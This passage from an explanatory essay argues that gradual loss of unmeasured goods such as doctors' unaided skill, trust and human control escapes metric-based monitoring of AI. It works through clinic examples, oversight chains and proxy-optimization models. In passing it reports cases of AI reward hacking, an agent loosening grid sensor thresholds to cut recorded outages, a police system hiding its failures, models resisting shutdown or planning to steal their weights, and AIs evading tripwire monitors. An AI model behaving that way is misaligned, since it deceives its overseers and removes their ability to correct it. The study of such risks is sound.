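# Why slow erosion of unmeasured goods escapes metric-based monitoring of AI systems

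## How monitoring is meant to lead to a decision to intervene

Metric-based monitoring means supervising a system by recording chosen numbers and acting when one of them crosses a set limit. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that developers and deployers have begun to monitor AI systems after release because tests in controlled settings cannot account for everything that happens in real use. This monitoring protects what the numbers track. An unmeasured good is something of value that no number in use tracks, such as a doctor's ability to work without the AI. Such a good can erode, declining in steps too small to attract attention one at a time. The people in charge may then never find a reason to intervene, even if they have all the power they need to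 stop the system.

### The assumption behind the off switch

People who hear that an AI system might do great harm often reply that someone can switch it off. The blog post *Idea: Safe Fallback Regulations for Widely Deployed AI* gives the reply in its usual form: "why can't we just unplug the misaligned AI?" (A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from those its makers intended.)

Most objections to relying on monitoring and intervention concern whether people could shut the system down. The forum post *Can't we just unplug it?* points out that a system might become powerful too fast for anyone to react. Society might also depend on the system so heavily that a shutdown would cause large disruptions, a problem the safe-fallback proposal tries to solve. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) addresses the worry that an AI might prevent its own shutdown because being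 off would interfere with its goals.

Even if the off switch worked at once, using it had no downside, and the AI did nothing to guard it, somebody would still have to decide when to press it, based on something they had noticed. *Why can't you just turn it off?* mentions a possible counterargument to its own pessimism, that the public will favour a shutdown as soon as the danger "becomes clear". This counterargument assumes that people will be able to notice the danger.

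Conitzer splits the assumption into two conditions. People must be able to judge well whether to shut the AI down, and they must then act on that judgment. He thinks neither is guaranteed, since people may have trouble assessing the AI and may be tempted to keep enjoying its benefits. *Can we just pull the plug?* (2025), an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, alleges a failure to act. It says that AI companies observed models planning to steal their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and found reasons to dismiss each incident. This is an advocate's account, and some of the dismissals may have been right. Those companies had incidents to assess, but slow erosion may produce none, so the difficulty begins with judging whether to shut the AI down.

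In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) responded to the public belief that a man-made machine must always stay open to human interference, an early form of the argument that people can just switch it off. He argued that the power to change a machine's course is not enough if people lack the information they need to decide whether to use it. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which a patient's muscles and motor nerves may be sound, but he cannot stand because he gets no sense of his body's position.

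Wiener worried mainly about speed. A machine that works through its data faster than people can follow may do its damage before they know they should turn it off. Erosion also keeps people from knowing when to intervene, but it does so by being too slow to notice. One of Wiener's examples comes close to this. A bottle factory runs on a program for maximum productivity. It does well by that measure, but its owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

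Software teams can automate a shutdown so that no one has to decide on it at the time. *AI Application Operations* (2026) describes trial releases in which monitored metrics act as gates, so that a bad reading sends the new version back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that enforced permissions and automatic containment can prevent some harmful actions without anyone identifying every dangerous behaviour individually. But a person must still choose the metric and limit for an automatic gate beforehand, and a permission can only block something that the AI does. It cannot block a doctor's slow loss of practice, which is not an action of the AI.

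### From a good to an action

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe human oversight as a loop in which people monitor a system, assess the risks against the goals of oversight, decide, and intervene. One of their examples is a radiology department that uses an AI tool to look for bleeding in head CT scans. Radiologists catch its errors case by case, while a clinical safety officer watches dashboards for trends. A governance committee can limit the tool to certain groups of patients, and the clinical lead can suspend it.

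A decision to intervene depends on a sequence of seven steps, which the radiology department can illustrate. Separating the monitoring loop into these steps helps show where a slow loss goes undetected.

1. A good is something people want to keep, in this case the correct and timely diagnosis of bleeding. People seldom think to list a good that they have never been short of, so a slow loss of it can begin before anyone thinks of watching for one.
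2. An indicator is a number that someone records to stand for the good, such as the share of AI reports that the radiologists correct. If the share falls because the radiologists have gradually stopped checking, the number looks better while diagnosis gets worse.
3. A baseline is the value with which staff compare the present measurement. If they keep recomputing it from recent data, they compare each bad month with a month that was nearly as bad.
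4. A test for change is a rule for telling a real shift from the ordinary scatter of the figures. A decline whose monthly step is smaller than the scatter can run for a long time before the test picks it out.
5. A trigger is a condition, stated in advance, that obliges someone to decide whether to intervene. A trigger that waits for an incident will never go off during a decline that contains none.
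6. A responsible person has the authority, the skill and the willingness to act. Over a long decline several people may hold the post in turn, each answering for only a small part of the loss.
7. An action may be to override an output, restrict the tool or suspend it. By the time anyone chooses to act, the staff may no longer be able to do the work alone, so that switching off the AI does harm of its own.

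Published guidance already covers many of the steps from monitoring to intervention. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) proposes asking the leaders of an organisation that uses AI what the existing baselines are, who is monitoring the system, which risk thresholds are in place, and "What would cause you to shut the AI system down?" Software teams keep what *AI Application Operations* calls runbooks, which are guides written in advance that specify an owner, the steps of an assessment and a fallback. However, Rao and colleagues list open questions for the field that include who should monitor, what they should monitor, and when and how they should do it.

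NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of a voluntary framework for managing AI risk, asks organisations to assign responsibility for superseding, disengaging or deactivating AI systems whose performance or outcomes are "inconsistent with intended use". This wording fits a tool that stops working better than one that finds bleeding as intended while radiologists forget how to find it themselves. Their lost ability could count as an outcome, but only after somebody had looked for it. The document also tells organisations to record the risks that they will not or cannot measure, and to consider ways of tracking risks for which no metric exists yet. These steps keep organisations aware of unmeasured risks, but do not by themselves supply a baseline or a trigger, without which nobody is obliged to decide whether to intervene.

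Regular recalibration is good practice, but it can keep a slow decline from triggering an intervention. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends recalibrating baselines and alert triggers at set intervals, such as monthly or quarterly, and after events like a model update. Otherwise, an outdated baseline would set off alarms after every harmless change. But when a metric is falling slowly, recalibration lowers the baseline along with it.

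Even a complete chain does not guarantee action. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that a hazard may go unaddressed if it is detected but nobody has usable authority to intervene. Gaube and colleagues consider the problem most serious when an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so, because this creates an illusion of control.

### Trust, skill, understanding and human control

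The argument concerns four goods, and each has familiar cases outside any laboratory.

Trust is a person's readiness to rely on someone or something. It is a good only when the other party deserves it, so losing misplaced trust is a gain. For example, a tenant reports a dripping tap because she expects her landlord to send a plumber. The landlord then brings in an AI that answers every message within a minute, but repairs take a little longer each season. Eventually she stops reporting small leaks. The recorded reply time stays excellent throughout, and the number of complaints falls.

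People's skill at a task is measured by their unaided performance, meaning how well they do it without the AI. A driver who has followed spoken directions for years may get lost in her own city when her phone dies, even though she had been arriving sooner than ever until then. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) connects this kind of loss with the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge identified in 1983: the more an automated system can do, the more its operators' skill and awareness degrade, so they are least prepared to step in when it matters most.

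Understanding a result means knowing why it came out as it did and what would change it. People can lose this understanding while remaining skilled with their tools. For example, a bookkeeper who used to prepare the quarterly accounts by hand could tell the bank why cash was short in March. Now that software compiles them, she still files them on time and without errors, but she cannot answer the bank's question. Wiener thought automation would cause both designers and operators to lose an effective understanding of many of the stages by which the machine reaches its conclusions.

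Human control over a system means that people have the power to change what it does, and the knowledge and readiness to use that power. Suppose a café manager approves a weekly rota drawn up by a program. In the first months she moves a few shifts around. A year later she approves the rota in seconds and no longer remembers who asked for Fridays off, although the button for rejecting it still works. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) argues that a human can be present in a process without controlling it, and cites reports that officers in active conflicts approved the outputs of AI targeting systems in as little as twenty seconds. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that, across whole societies, small advances in AI could add up to an effectively irreversible loss of human influence.

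### Erosion, sudden failure and concealment

Monitoring is good at prompting people to investigate sudden failures. When a server goes down, or a new version of the tool starts missing bleeds, the figures jump and someone asks what happened. Slow erosion produces no jump to prompt that question. Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019) suggests that even a whole society might go wrong without passing a discrete point at which people agree that it has.

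Erosion can still lead to a sudden failure. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes what happens to people who review the work of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own over many steps. Repeated approval requests make reviewers less careful until they approve by reflex, and over time they may lose the knowledge they need to judge the outputs at all. This can begin long before a failure gets past them. An inquiry into the eventual accident may then focus on the error the reviewers missed rather than on the earlier problem, that they had stopped checking.

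An AI that deliberately hides its conduct from the people who oversee it poses a different problem. Discussing tripwires, which are monitors for dangerous thoughts or actions by an AI, Conitzer observes that people may not know what to look for, "especially if the AI wishes to avoid detection". People may not know what to look for even when the AI is not deceptive. The driver's phone gave her correct directions at every turn, and the rota program hid nothing from the manager. A perfect lie detector for AI systems would have found nothing in either case. Honest, useful systems can therefore cause erosion even if researchers solve deception completely.

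### The clinic example

The following case is invented, with round figures that make it easy to calculate with.

A clinic adopts an AI that helps its doctors find lesions (patches of abnormal tissue) by marking suspicious spots on the screen during an examination. The clinic records the detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctors find at least one lesion. The rate rises from 28% before the AI arrives to 34% with the AI in use.

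The doctors also have an unaided rate, the share they would reach with similar patients if the AI were off. It starts at the same 28% and falls by 0.25 percentage points a month, reaching 22% after 24 months. Nobody records this rate. To measure it, the clinic would have to examine some patients without the AI, and with the recorded rate at 34%, a manager could fairly ask why any patient should go without it.

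The clinic may well have the whole chain in place for lesion detection, from the indicator to a clinical lead who can suspend the tool, and that chain would probably catch an AI fault that lowered the recorded rate. But the clinic has no indicator for the doctors' unaided skill, so the chain can't alert anyone to a decline. No one at the clinic has been careless in any ordinary sense, and the doctors do find more lesions than before. The steady fall in the unaided rate is a simplifying assumption, since a real loss might come quickly and then level off, or never come. How much the clinic should mind depends on how often its doctors will have to work without the AI, and on how much of their old skill they need in order to notice when it is wrong.

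## Which goods get measured and which do not

Whether a good gets measured depends largely on how easy it is to measure. The clinic records its detection rate because this takes almost no effort. Doctors already note what they found at the end of every examination, and software can total the notes overnight. To record the doctors' detection rate without the AI, the clinic would have to decide to do so, set aside a budget and run some examinations with the AI turned off.

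### What makes a number easy to record

A number is likely to reach a dashboard if it is cheap to collect, arrives quickly and comes in units that staff can count. It also helps if the number means the same thing at every site, if people can trace a change in it to one product, and if existing logs already contain it. None of these six conditions concerns how much the number matters. The detection rate meets all six. For example, a neighbouring clinic counts lesions in much the same way, and when the rate jumps in the month the AI arrives, most people will credit the AI.

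Skill fails several of them. The unaided rate is as countable as the detection rate, but it is expensive to measure, and no log contains it while the AI is always on. If it fell, the clinic would also struggle to say why, since doctors retire, new ones arrive and the mix of patients changes.

It is easy to ask people about trust, but their answers are hard to interpret. The landlord whose AI answers messages could ask his tenants to rate him from one to five. Since only deserved trust is worth keeping, he would have to compare the ratings with how reliably he gets things repaired. If the score fell, he would not know whether tenants had lost confidence in the AI, the plumber or him. Signs of approval can also mislead, as OpenAI found in 2025 when it withdrew a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users.

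To find out whether the bookkeeper still understands her accounts, someone has to ask her why cash was short in March and judge the answer. The judge needs to understand the accounts too, so the test gets harder to run as understanding declines across the firm. Another firm would ask different questions, so the scores couldn't be compared.

Human control is hard to measure even with plenty of logs. The café's rota program can store every approval, every edit and the seconds between them. But if the manager makes fewer edits, the log doesn't show whether the program has improved or she has stopped reading. To find out, the owner would have to slip a few bad rotas into the queue and see whether she rejected them. That takes time and may annoy her, and a bad rota that gets through leaves a shift without staff.

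The delays in the table below are for a workplace where nobody tests for the loss. They are rough judgements based on these examples, and real delays will vary widely.

| Good | Usual indicator in its place | What a direct measurement would require | Delay before a loss would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Reply times, satisfaction scores, number of complaints | Asking people what they would rely on the system for, and checking separately how far it deserves that | Months or years, by which time people may have left or stopped reporting problems |
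| Skill | Output and accuracy with the AI on | Having the same people do comparable tasks with the AI off, more than once | Until the AI is unavailable, or makes an error that staff should have caught |
| Understanding | Work finished on time and without errors | Asking people to explain a result and say what would change it, before a competent judge | Until an outsider asks why, or conditions change |
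| Human control | Share of outputs that a person approved | Planting known errors and seeing whether reviewers stop them | Until someone needs to overrule the system |

Every indicator in the second column can improve while the good beside it declines.

### What evaluators measured in 2025 and 2026

Measurement is patchy even for effects that developers could record in-house. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) audited evaluations of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. They collected 186 reports that developers published when releasing a model, and 248 later sources, most of them by outside evaluators. Sixteen volunteers with backgrounds in AI research scored the material on seven kinds of social impact. A report scored 0 if it contained no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention such as "We check for X",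 2 for a concrete result with little detail on the method, and 3 for enough detail to make sense of the result. The scale differed slightly for environmental impact and financial costs. For the 390 items that two people scored independently, the two scores were identical 85% of the time, a respectable rate for such judgements.

| Kind of impact | Release reports with no evaluation, out of 186 |
|---|---|
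| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 93 (50%) |
| Financial costs | 100 (54%) |
| Environmental costs | 109 (59%) |
| Unequal performance across groups | 121 (65%) |
| Bias and stereotypes | 125 (67%) |
| Privacy and data protection | 154 (83%) |
| Working conditions of data workers and content moderators | 171 (92%) |

Outside evaluators scored much higher than developers, averaging 2.64 against 0.77. The gap is probably due partly to sampling, since Reuel and colleagues counted every release report, including those with no relevant evaluations, but found outside sources by searching for evaluations. Outside evaluators contributed nothing on the working conditions of data workers and moderators, a topic on which they rely on developers to disclose the facts.

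Ten interviews with people at model developers suggest why coverage is so uneven. One interviewee said that companies know more about how to measure sensitive content, while the other categories were "fairly nebulous and hard to measure". Another said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The sample is small, and few developers outside Europe and North America responded.

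Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because developers reported environmental impacts more often before late 2023 than they have since, and they presumably still know how. One interviewee called the environment "a touchy subject" on which companies would rather report nothing than look bad. This suggests adding a seventh property to the other six: people are more likely to put a number on a dashboard if it won't embarrass them.

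The seven categories do not include trust, skill, understanding or human control. Reuel and colleagues deliberately left out effects on people and society, including trust and the concentration of authority, because these depend on how people use a model in a particular setting. That was a sensible limit for an audit of general-purpose models, but it means the audit does not show how often the four goods are measured. If half of release reports contain nothing on hate speech and similar content, which a developer can test for before release, even fewer probably cover effects that develop over years in other people's workplaces, though this is an inference from the audit rather than one of its findings.

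System cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model and its safety tests, mostly concern the model's conduct. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes tests of safeguards, user wellbeing, honesty and alignment. Anthropic reported on user wellbeing again in July 2026 for Claude Opus 5, along with child safety, bias and compliance with its usage policy. OpenAI describes monitoring GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, for misaligned behaviour whenever the model uses tools for outside customers. OpenAI also published a safety overview covering Astra's ability to attack computer systems and its resistance to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards).

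User wellbeing comes closest to the four goods, and tests of it may pick up some kinds of dependence. But in its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic treats wellbeing as a matter of how the model responds to prompts. Such a test could show whether the model encourages a lonely user to depend on it. A good score is no evidence either way about skill, such as whether a programmer who has worked with the model for a year can still find bugs without it, because the programmer takes no part in the test.

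*Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyses 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude for signs of disempowerment. The researchers wanted in principle to measure every form of disempowerment, but concentrated on one that was "tractable to investigate", namely whether a conversation moves people towards false beliefs, inauthentic value judgements, or actions that conflict with their own values. The choice makes sense because the company already has the conversations. But chat logs don't show how well the same people make decisions without the assistant.

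National statistics are little help in detecting a gradual loss of skill. According to the US National Academies, measurement of businesses and workers has traditionally covered profits, employment, investment, productivity, earnings, and skills by occupation and education. These figures record a doctor's skill by her job and her degree, which she keeps even if she can no longer find a lesion unaided. *Making AI Count*, a paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, argues that AI changes service quality and the organisation of work in ways that official data reflect poorly. It recommends statistics that track individual tasks and their outcomes.

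### Why automation may follow measurement

Ease of measurement may also determine which tasks people hand over to AI. Economists have usually divided work into routine tasks, which machines can take over, and non-routine tasks, which they can't. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, instead divide it into work that someone can measure and work that nobody can measure yet. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work.) They argue that machines can automate any task that people can reduce to a metric, however prestigious it was, and that as machine output becomes cheap, the scarce input is the human time needed to verify it.

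They express this as a formal model in which every task has two costs. The cost to automate falls as computing power and the stock of public and private knowledge grow. The cost to verify is

cost to verify = w × t / S

where w is the wage of the expert who does the checking, t is the feedback latency (the time before the truth about an outcome comes out), and S is the expert's accumulated experience. A compiler reports a programmer's error in milliseconds, while an investor in a start-up may wait years to learn whether the money was well spent. A long wait raises the cost even when the expert does little in the meantime, because she remains answerable for an error that nobody has found yet.

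A firm automates a task when the machine costs less than a person's wage, and it can afford to verify the task when checking costs less than some budget. Catalini and his co-authors define the measurability gap as the share of tasks that meet the first condition minus the share that meet the second. If AI can affordably do 60% of tasks and people can affordably check 35%, the gap is 25 percentage points. But if 10 of those 35 points are tasks that AI cannot yet do affordably, people can affordably check only 25 of the 60 points, which leaves 35% of all tasks affordable to automate but not to check. The gap is therefore the minimum share of tasks open to this risky automation.

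The model divides by experience, S, so the cost of checking the AI rises as skill erodes. If the doctors' unaided rate in the clinic example stands in for S, its fall from 28% to 22% raises that cost by about 27% (28 divided by 22), with wages and delays unchanged.

The model also explains why S might shrink. Experience grows through study and practice and fades at a steady rate. Because the model multiplies study by practice, no amount of study builds experience once practice reaches zero. Firms that give entry-level work to AI remove the practice that turned juniors into experts, a problem that Catalini and colleagues call the missing junior loop. They suggest that deliberate practice in simulations could remedy this if somebody sets aside the time. In one of their examples, an AI tutor earns high engagement and satisfaction scores by giving pupils the answers, while the pupils become less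 capable.

These results are theoretical. The equations follow from assumptions that keep the mathematics manageable, and the fall in S comes from the model, not from observation. The paper does cite outside evidence from Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found in 2025 that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 16% in relative terms in occupations exposed to AI, mainly where AI replaced work instead of supporting it. This fits the missing junior loop, but it is a finding about jobs and doesn't show whether those young people will be worse at checking AI in ten years.

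A second difficulty is how the model defines checking. Whenever a form of checking becomes measurable, as when a programmer writes an automatic test, the model counts it as execution. The checking left to humans is then unmeasurable by definition, which makes its continued scarcity less surprising. In practice, the important question is how quickly the time needed for checking can fall. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?*, a press summary, describes the time a person needs to check AI work as "fixed by biology", but in the model both experience and better tools reduce it. Firms in the model can also use AI to check AI, but with a heavy assumed penalty because the checker may share the blind spots of the system it checks. If the penalty is actually small, much of the bottleneck would disappear, and the paper does not estimate its size.

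*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), a paper on software engineering, offers some independent support, though it too presents a framework rather than measurements. It identifies two bottlenecks when AI agents write software. People must judge whether the stated requirements match what people wanted, and the software's real-world behaviour must be evaluated, which often takes substantial resources. The paper also cites the argument that AI advances fastest where people can check solutions easily and reliably.

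The model's most doubtful simplification for slow erosion is treating feedback latency as a fixed property of each task. The delay depends partly on whether anyone will pay for a trial to detect the loss. The doctors' loss of skill could stay hidden for years if the clinic waited for an accident, but a trial with the AI switched off might reveal it in weeks.

### When leaving a good unmeasured is sensible

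There are good reasons to leave some goods unmeasured. Measurement takes money and attention, and a clinic that tested everything its doctors can do would have little time left for patients. A metric can also do damage once people start working towards it. Reuel and colleagues warn that pressure to report could produce superficial compliance, and that new reporting duties could burden small developers most. They add that a badly designed test can itself do harm, such as a bias evaluation that recognises only two genders.

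Most unmeasured goods are also stable, because the daily practice that created them continues. Nobody records whether the clinic's doctors can still ask a patient about her symptoms, but they do it all day, and a colleague would notice if one of them couldn't. A good comes under pressure when people stop practising, when someone rewards a competing metric, or when the staff who have the knowledge leave. Managers can often see these changes without measuring the good. The clinic's managers know from the first day that its doctors no longer search for lesions unaided.

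Before the AI arrived, the clinic's recorded detection rate was also its doctors' unaided rate, 28%, so the clinic was measuring their skill without trying to. Afterwards, the rate recorded under the same name described doctor and AI together, which left the clinic with no measure of the doctors' own skill just when that skill was at risk of eroding.

If the clinic waits for signs of trouble before measuring how well its doctors detect lesions without the AI, the test will miss more lesions. Suppose it examines 100 patients without the AI. At the start, it can expect to find lesions in 28 of them, compared with 34 if it used the AI. After 24 months, it can expect to find them in only 22, twelve fewer than with the AI. Repeating the examinations with the AI would catch some of the missed lesions. Testing doctors on stored recordings would avoid any effect on patients, although watching a recording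 is not quite the same skill as conducting an examination.

People have less reason to game an occasional test, and so distort its results, if nobody's pay or promotion depends on it. The clinic might still reasonably decline to run one if it no longer needs the skill.

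## How optimizing measured goods can wear down unmeasured ones

When people push hard to improve a measured good, they can erode an unmeasured one that depends on the same time, money or attention. This loss is called displacement when it happens because effort or resources move to the measured good, and it can occur without anyone intending it.

In the clinic example, a manager who wants the highest detection rate leaves the AI on for every examination. The doctors then get no practice at searching without it, so their skill can decline even though she didn't choose that.

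### Why effort follows rewards

Economists worked out the logic of displacement for employees decades ago. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, modelled an employer who wants someone to do several tasks and can measure some of them better than others. In a simplified version, a teacher spends t₁ hours a week drilling her pupils for a test and t₂ hours encouraging their curiosity. The school sees only the test score, which equals t₁ plus luck. It pays her a fixed sum β plus α for each point of the score. How tired she gets, C, depends only on her total hours. On average she is left with

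β + α × t₁ − C(t₁ + t₂)

If the teacher moves an hour from curiosity to drilling, she earns α more and gets no more tired. If she cares only about money and rest, she will therefore spend all her hours on drilling for any α above zero. A larger α makes her work longer, but she spends the extra hours on drilling too.

Setting α to zero removes the teacher's financial incentive to favor the measured task. If she likes teaching enough to put in a decent week anyway, she then has no reason to neglect either task. This let Holmstrom and Milgrom explain why some employers pay a fixed wage even when they have good, objective measures of output and employees who respond strongly to incentives.

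Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the same reasoning to AI. Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting gaps in an evaluation, without doing what the designers wanted. In this model an AI's output has N qualities, the evaluation covers only K of them, and the AI has a fixed budget of effort to divide among them all. It divides the budget as if each quality had this weight:

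- for a measured quality, λ × r + (1 − λ) × w
- for an unmeasured quality, (1 − λ) × w

Here w is how much the designer values the quality, r is how much the evaluation rewards it, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how much the evaluation drives the AI's behaviour. At λ = 0, the AI would do exactly what the designer wants. At any higher λ, unmeasured qualities lose weight relative to measured ones. Wang and Huang prove that the AI then never puts more effort into unmeasured qualities than the designer would, and normally puts in less.

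They also expect the problem to grow as AI systems use more tools. Each tool adds at least one quality to check, such as whether the AI used it properly, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If a fifth of all pairs interact, a system with 10 tools has at least 19 such qualities, and one with 100 tools has at least 1,090. Two checks per tool could cover all the qualities of the first system, but at most 18% of those of the second. Some interactions are probably more worth checking than others, though, so the share of real value left unchecked could be much smaller than this count suggests.

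### A case with ten units of effort

A small example shows how large the loss can be. Suppose there are ten units of effort to divide between a measured good, a, and an unmeasured one, b. The true value is ln a + ln b, where ln is the natural logarithm, so each extra unit of either good adds less than the last. The proxy, the indicator used as the target, is ln a alone.

| Effort on a | Effort on b | Proxy | True value |
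|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1.61 | 3.22 |
| 6 | 4 | 1.79 | 3.18 |
| 7 | 3 | 1.95 | 3.04 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.08 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 2.29 | about 0 |

The even split gives the highest true value. Moving the first unit away from b lowers true value by only 0.04 and raises the proxy by 0.18, so even someone who could measure true value directly might not think the loss worth mentioning. The move from 8 to 9 lowers true value by nearly 0.6, and the last step in the table lowers it by 2.2. The proxy rises throughout but can never pass ln 10, or about 2.30, while true value has no lower limit. At 9.99 and 0.01, true value is about −2.3.

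Wang and Huang's λ shows how strongly the proxy must drive behaviour to do this much damage. If the designer values both goods equally and the evaluation rewards a at the same rate, effort on a is 10 / (2 − λ). (Logarithms break one of the paper's technical conditions, that zero effort produces zero quality, but the direction of the result is the same.) At λ = 0.5, the split is about 6.7 to 3.3 and the true value is 3.10, only slightly below the best possible. The split of 9 to 1 requires a λ of about 0.89, and 9.9 to 0.1 requires 0.99. The paper therefore proves that some displacement will occur, but not that it will be large enough to matter, which depends on how far people or machines still act on what the metric leaves out.

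### How bad an incomplete target can get

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) asked when such losses have no limit. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, and her utility U rises with each. The possible states of the world are those that satisfy a constraint, C ≤ 0. C also rises with each attribute, so beyond some point she can have more of one only by accepting less of another. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. The AI receives a proxy that rises with some of the attributes but leaves out at least one, and it changes the world to increase that proxy for as long as it can.

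The paper's first theorem is that if this process settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the AI could lower it a little, use the room this frees to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score, so the process would not have settled.

The lowest possible value might be tolerable. For example, if a rule reserved three of the ten units for b, the true value could not drop below 3.04. The second theorem gives the condition for unlimited loss. For every level of utility u, the set of states that are both possible and worth at least u must be compact, which loosely means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. If this holds, then for any incomplete proxy the AI optimizes and any level u, however low, utility ends up at u or below, provided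 a missing attribute can fall far enough. Goods that substitute perfectly for each other fail the condition, so the guarantee does not apply to them. If the true value were a + b instead of ln a + ln b, every row of the table would be worth ten, and displacement would do no harm.

In an example from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, a system that recommends online content affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Overall value is the sum of the four, and their squares cannot add up to more than 100. Suppose they start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and the proxy counts only the first two. Optimizing the proxy can first bring all four to 5, for the best possible total of 20. If no attribute can go below zero, further optimization ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero, for a total of 14.1. A review halfway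 through would have correctly found that the system was making things better. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own calculation, overall value also rose at first, levelled off and then fell, whichever two attributes they put in the proxy.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion about very capable AI systems with a fixed goal defined in terms of outcomes. In one of their examples, an AI agent maintains a power grid's software and is rewarded for reducing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the sensor thresholds that trigger them. This reduces outages but raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout. They also prove a more hopeful result, Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, some proxy that contains very little information about what people want can still leave them better off than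 before, as long as the AI optimizes it only gently.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. One is to make the AI hold constant every attribute missing from the proxy, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. They concede that this is hard to do when the missing attributes are many and unknown. The other is to change the proxy regularly. Each time, a person picks the attributes she cares most about in the current state, relative to the resources they use, and the AI optimizes those. This works if the AI wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for her to react. For instance, if ten units are split 2 to 8 between attributes a and b, optimizing a alone helps until the split reaches 5 to 5, when she should stop the AI or change the proxy.

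She has to see b to know when that point arrives. In the model she can, because the person observes the whole state of the world at every step, including whatever the proxy leaves out. The second remedy therefore suits goods that people watch but haven't put in the target. If nobody observes a good, nobody can tell 5 to 5 apart from any other moment in what looks like a steady improvement.

### When unmeasured goods hold steady or improve

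These results hold only if the measured and unmeasured goods compete for the same resource, such as time or money. An unmeasured good with its own protected time or budget won't be displaced, though it may decline for other reasons.

A larger total budget is no substitute for that protection. Suppose AI doubles the ten units to twenty. If b keeps its five units, the true value rises from 3.22 to 4.32. But if optimizing the proxy leaves b with only 0.2 of the twenty units, the true value falls to 1.38.

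Goods can also rise together. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) explains that economists call two tasks substitutes when effort on one makes effort on the other harder, and complements when it makes it easier. A spillover, in which work on one good directly produces some of the other, has a similar effect to complements. If every unit put into a also produces half a unit of b, then putting all ten units into a is the best choice, and a manager who optimizes the proxy will make it. This would happen at the clinic if the doctors learned from the AI's marks to recognise lesions they used to miss, since their unaided rate would then rise along with the recorded one.

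Wang and Huang say that nobody working on AI alignment should be able to deny their axioms, which are indeed modest. But their result also assumes, separately from the axioms, that each quality depends only on the effort devoted to it, which rules out spillovers. Whether AI use at work is more like drilling for a test or being taught depends on the job, so a theorem can't settle it.

### Christiano's argument and its critics

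The opening half of *What failure looks like* is the first full statement of displacement as a danger from AI, although Christiano wrote that none of the essay's concerns were new. He first contrasts persuading Bob to vote for Alice with helping Bob work out whether he should. Anyone can get better at persuasion by trial and error because the results come in quickly, but helping Bob decide requires understanding, since no quick result shows whether Alice would help create the society he wants. Christiano draws the same contrast between reducing reported crime and preventing crime, and between raising people's reported satisfaction and helping them live well.

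Machine learning is trial and error on a huge scale, so Christiano expects it to widen the gap between measured and unmeasured goals. An automated police force might at first reduce complaints by solving problems, and later by hiding its failures and discouraging people from complaining. People would notice some of this and improve the proxies. In a later story from 2021, Christiano has them add sensors and audits too. But eventually the system would become too complicated for people to repair by reasoning about it, so they would leave the repairs to trial and error, which would also aim at something measurable.

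Measured and unmeasured goods compete for effort in the economists' models, but for influence over what happens in Christiano's account. Economic growth does not make influence less scarce, so everyone could get richer while human deliberation determined a shrinking share of events.

*Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a forum post by Grue_Slinky, raises three objections but doesn't claim that any is decisive. The first is historical. In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, which made a large class of optimization problems solvable in practice. He later used it to plan his diet, and told his wife to feed him whatever the computer recommended. The first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig removed vinegar from the list, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts he went back to a common-sense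 diet. The episode suggests that people notice when an optimizer has got their goal wrong and stop following its recommendations.

That account is fair when the mistake is obvious. Dantzig saw the whole answer before supper and didn't need a measurement to know it was absurd. But a diet that met every listed requirement and lacked a nutrient he had never heard of would have looked fine, and he might have followed it for years.

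Donald Hobson made a related objection in the comments under *What failure looks like*. He imagined an AI that is told to reduce crime and lowers reported crime by making the crime report form longer. People would quickly notice and fix this, and the AI would need many such rounds to find a trick that nobody noticed. Each failure would also create distrust and slow deployment, so Hobson expected such systems to be about as well aligned as modern capitalism, as long as they were only slightly better than those of the time. But if people remove every trick they notice and let the AI keep looking, the tricks that remain will be the ones they don't notice.

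Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, asked why people wouldn't simply reverse course in time. He proposed five reasons:

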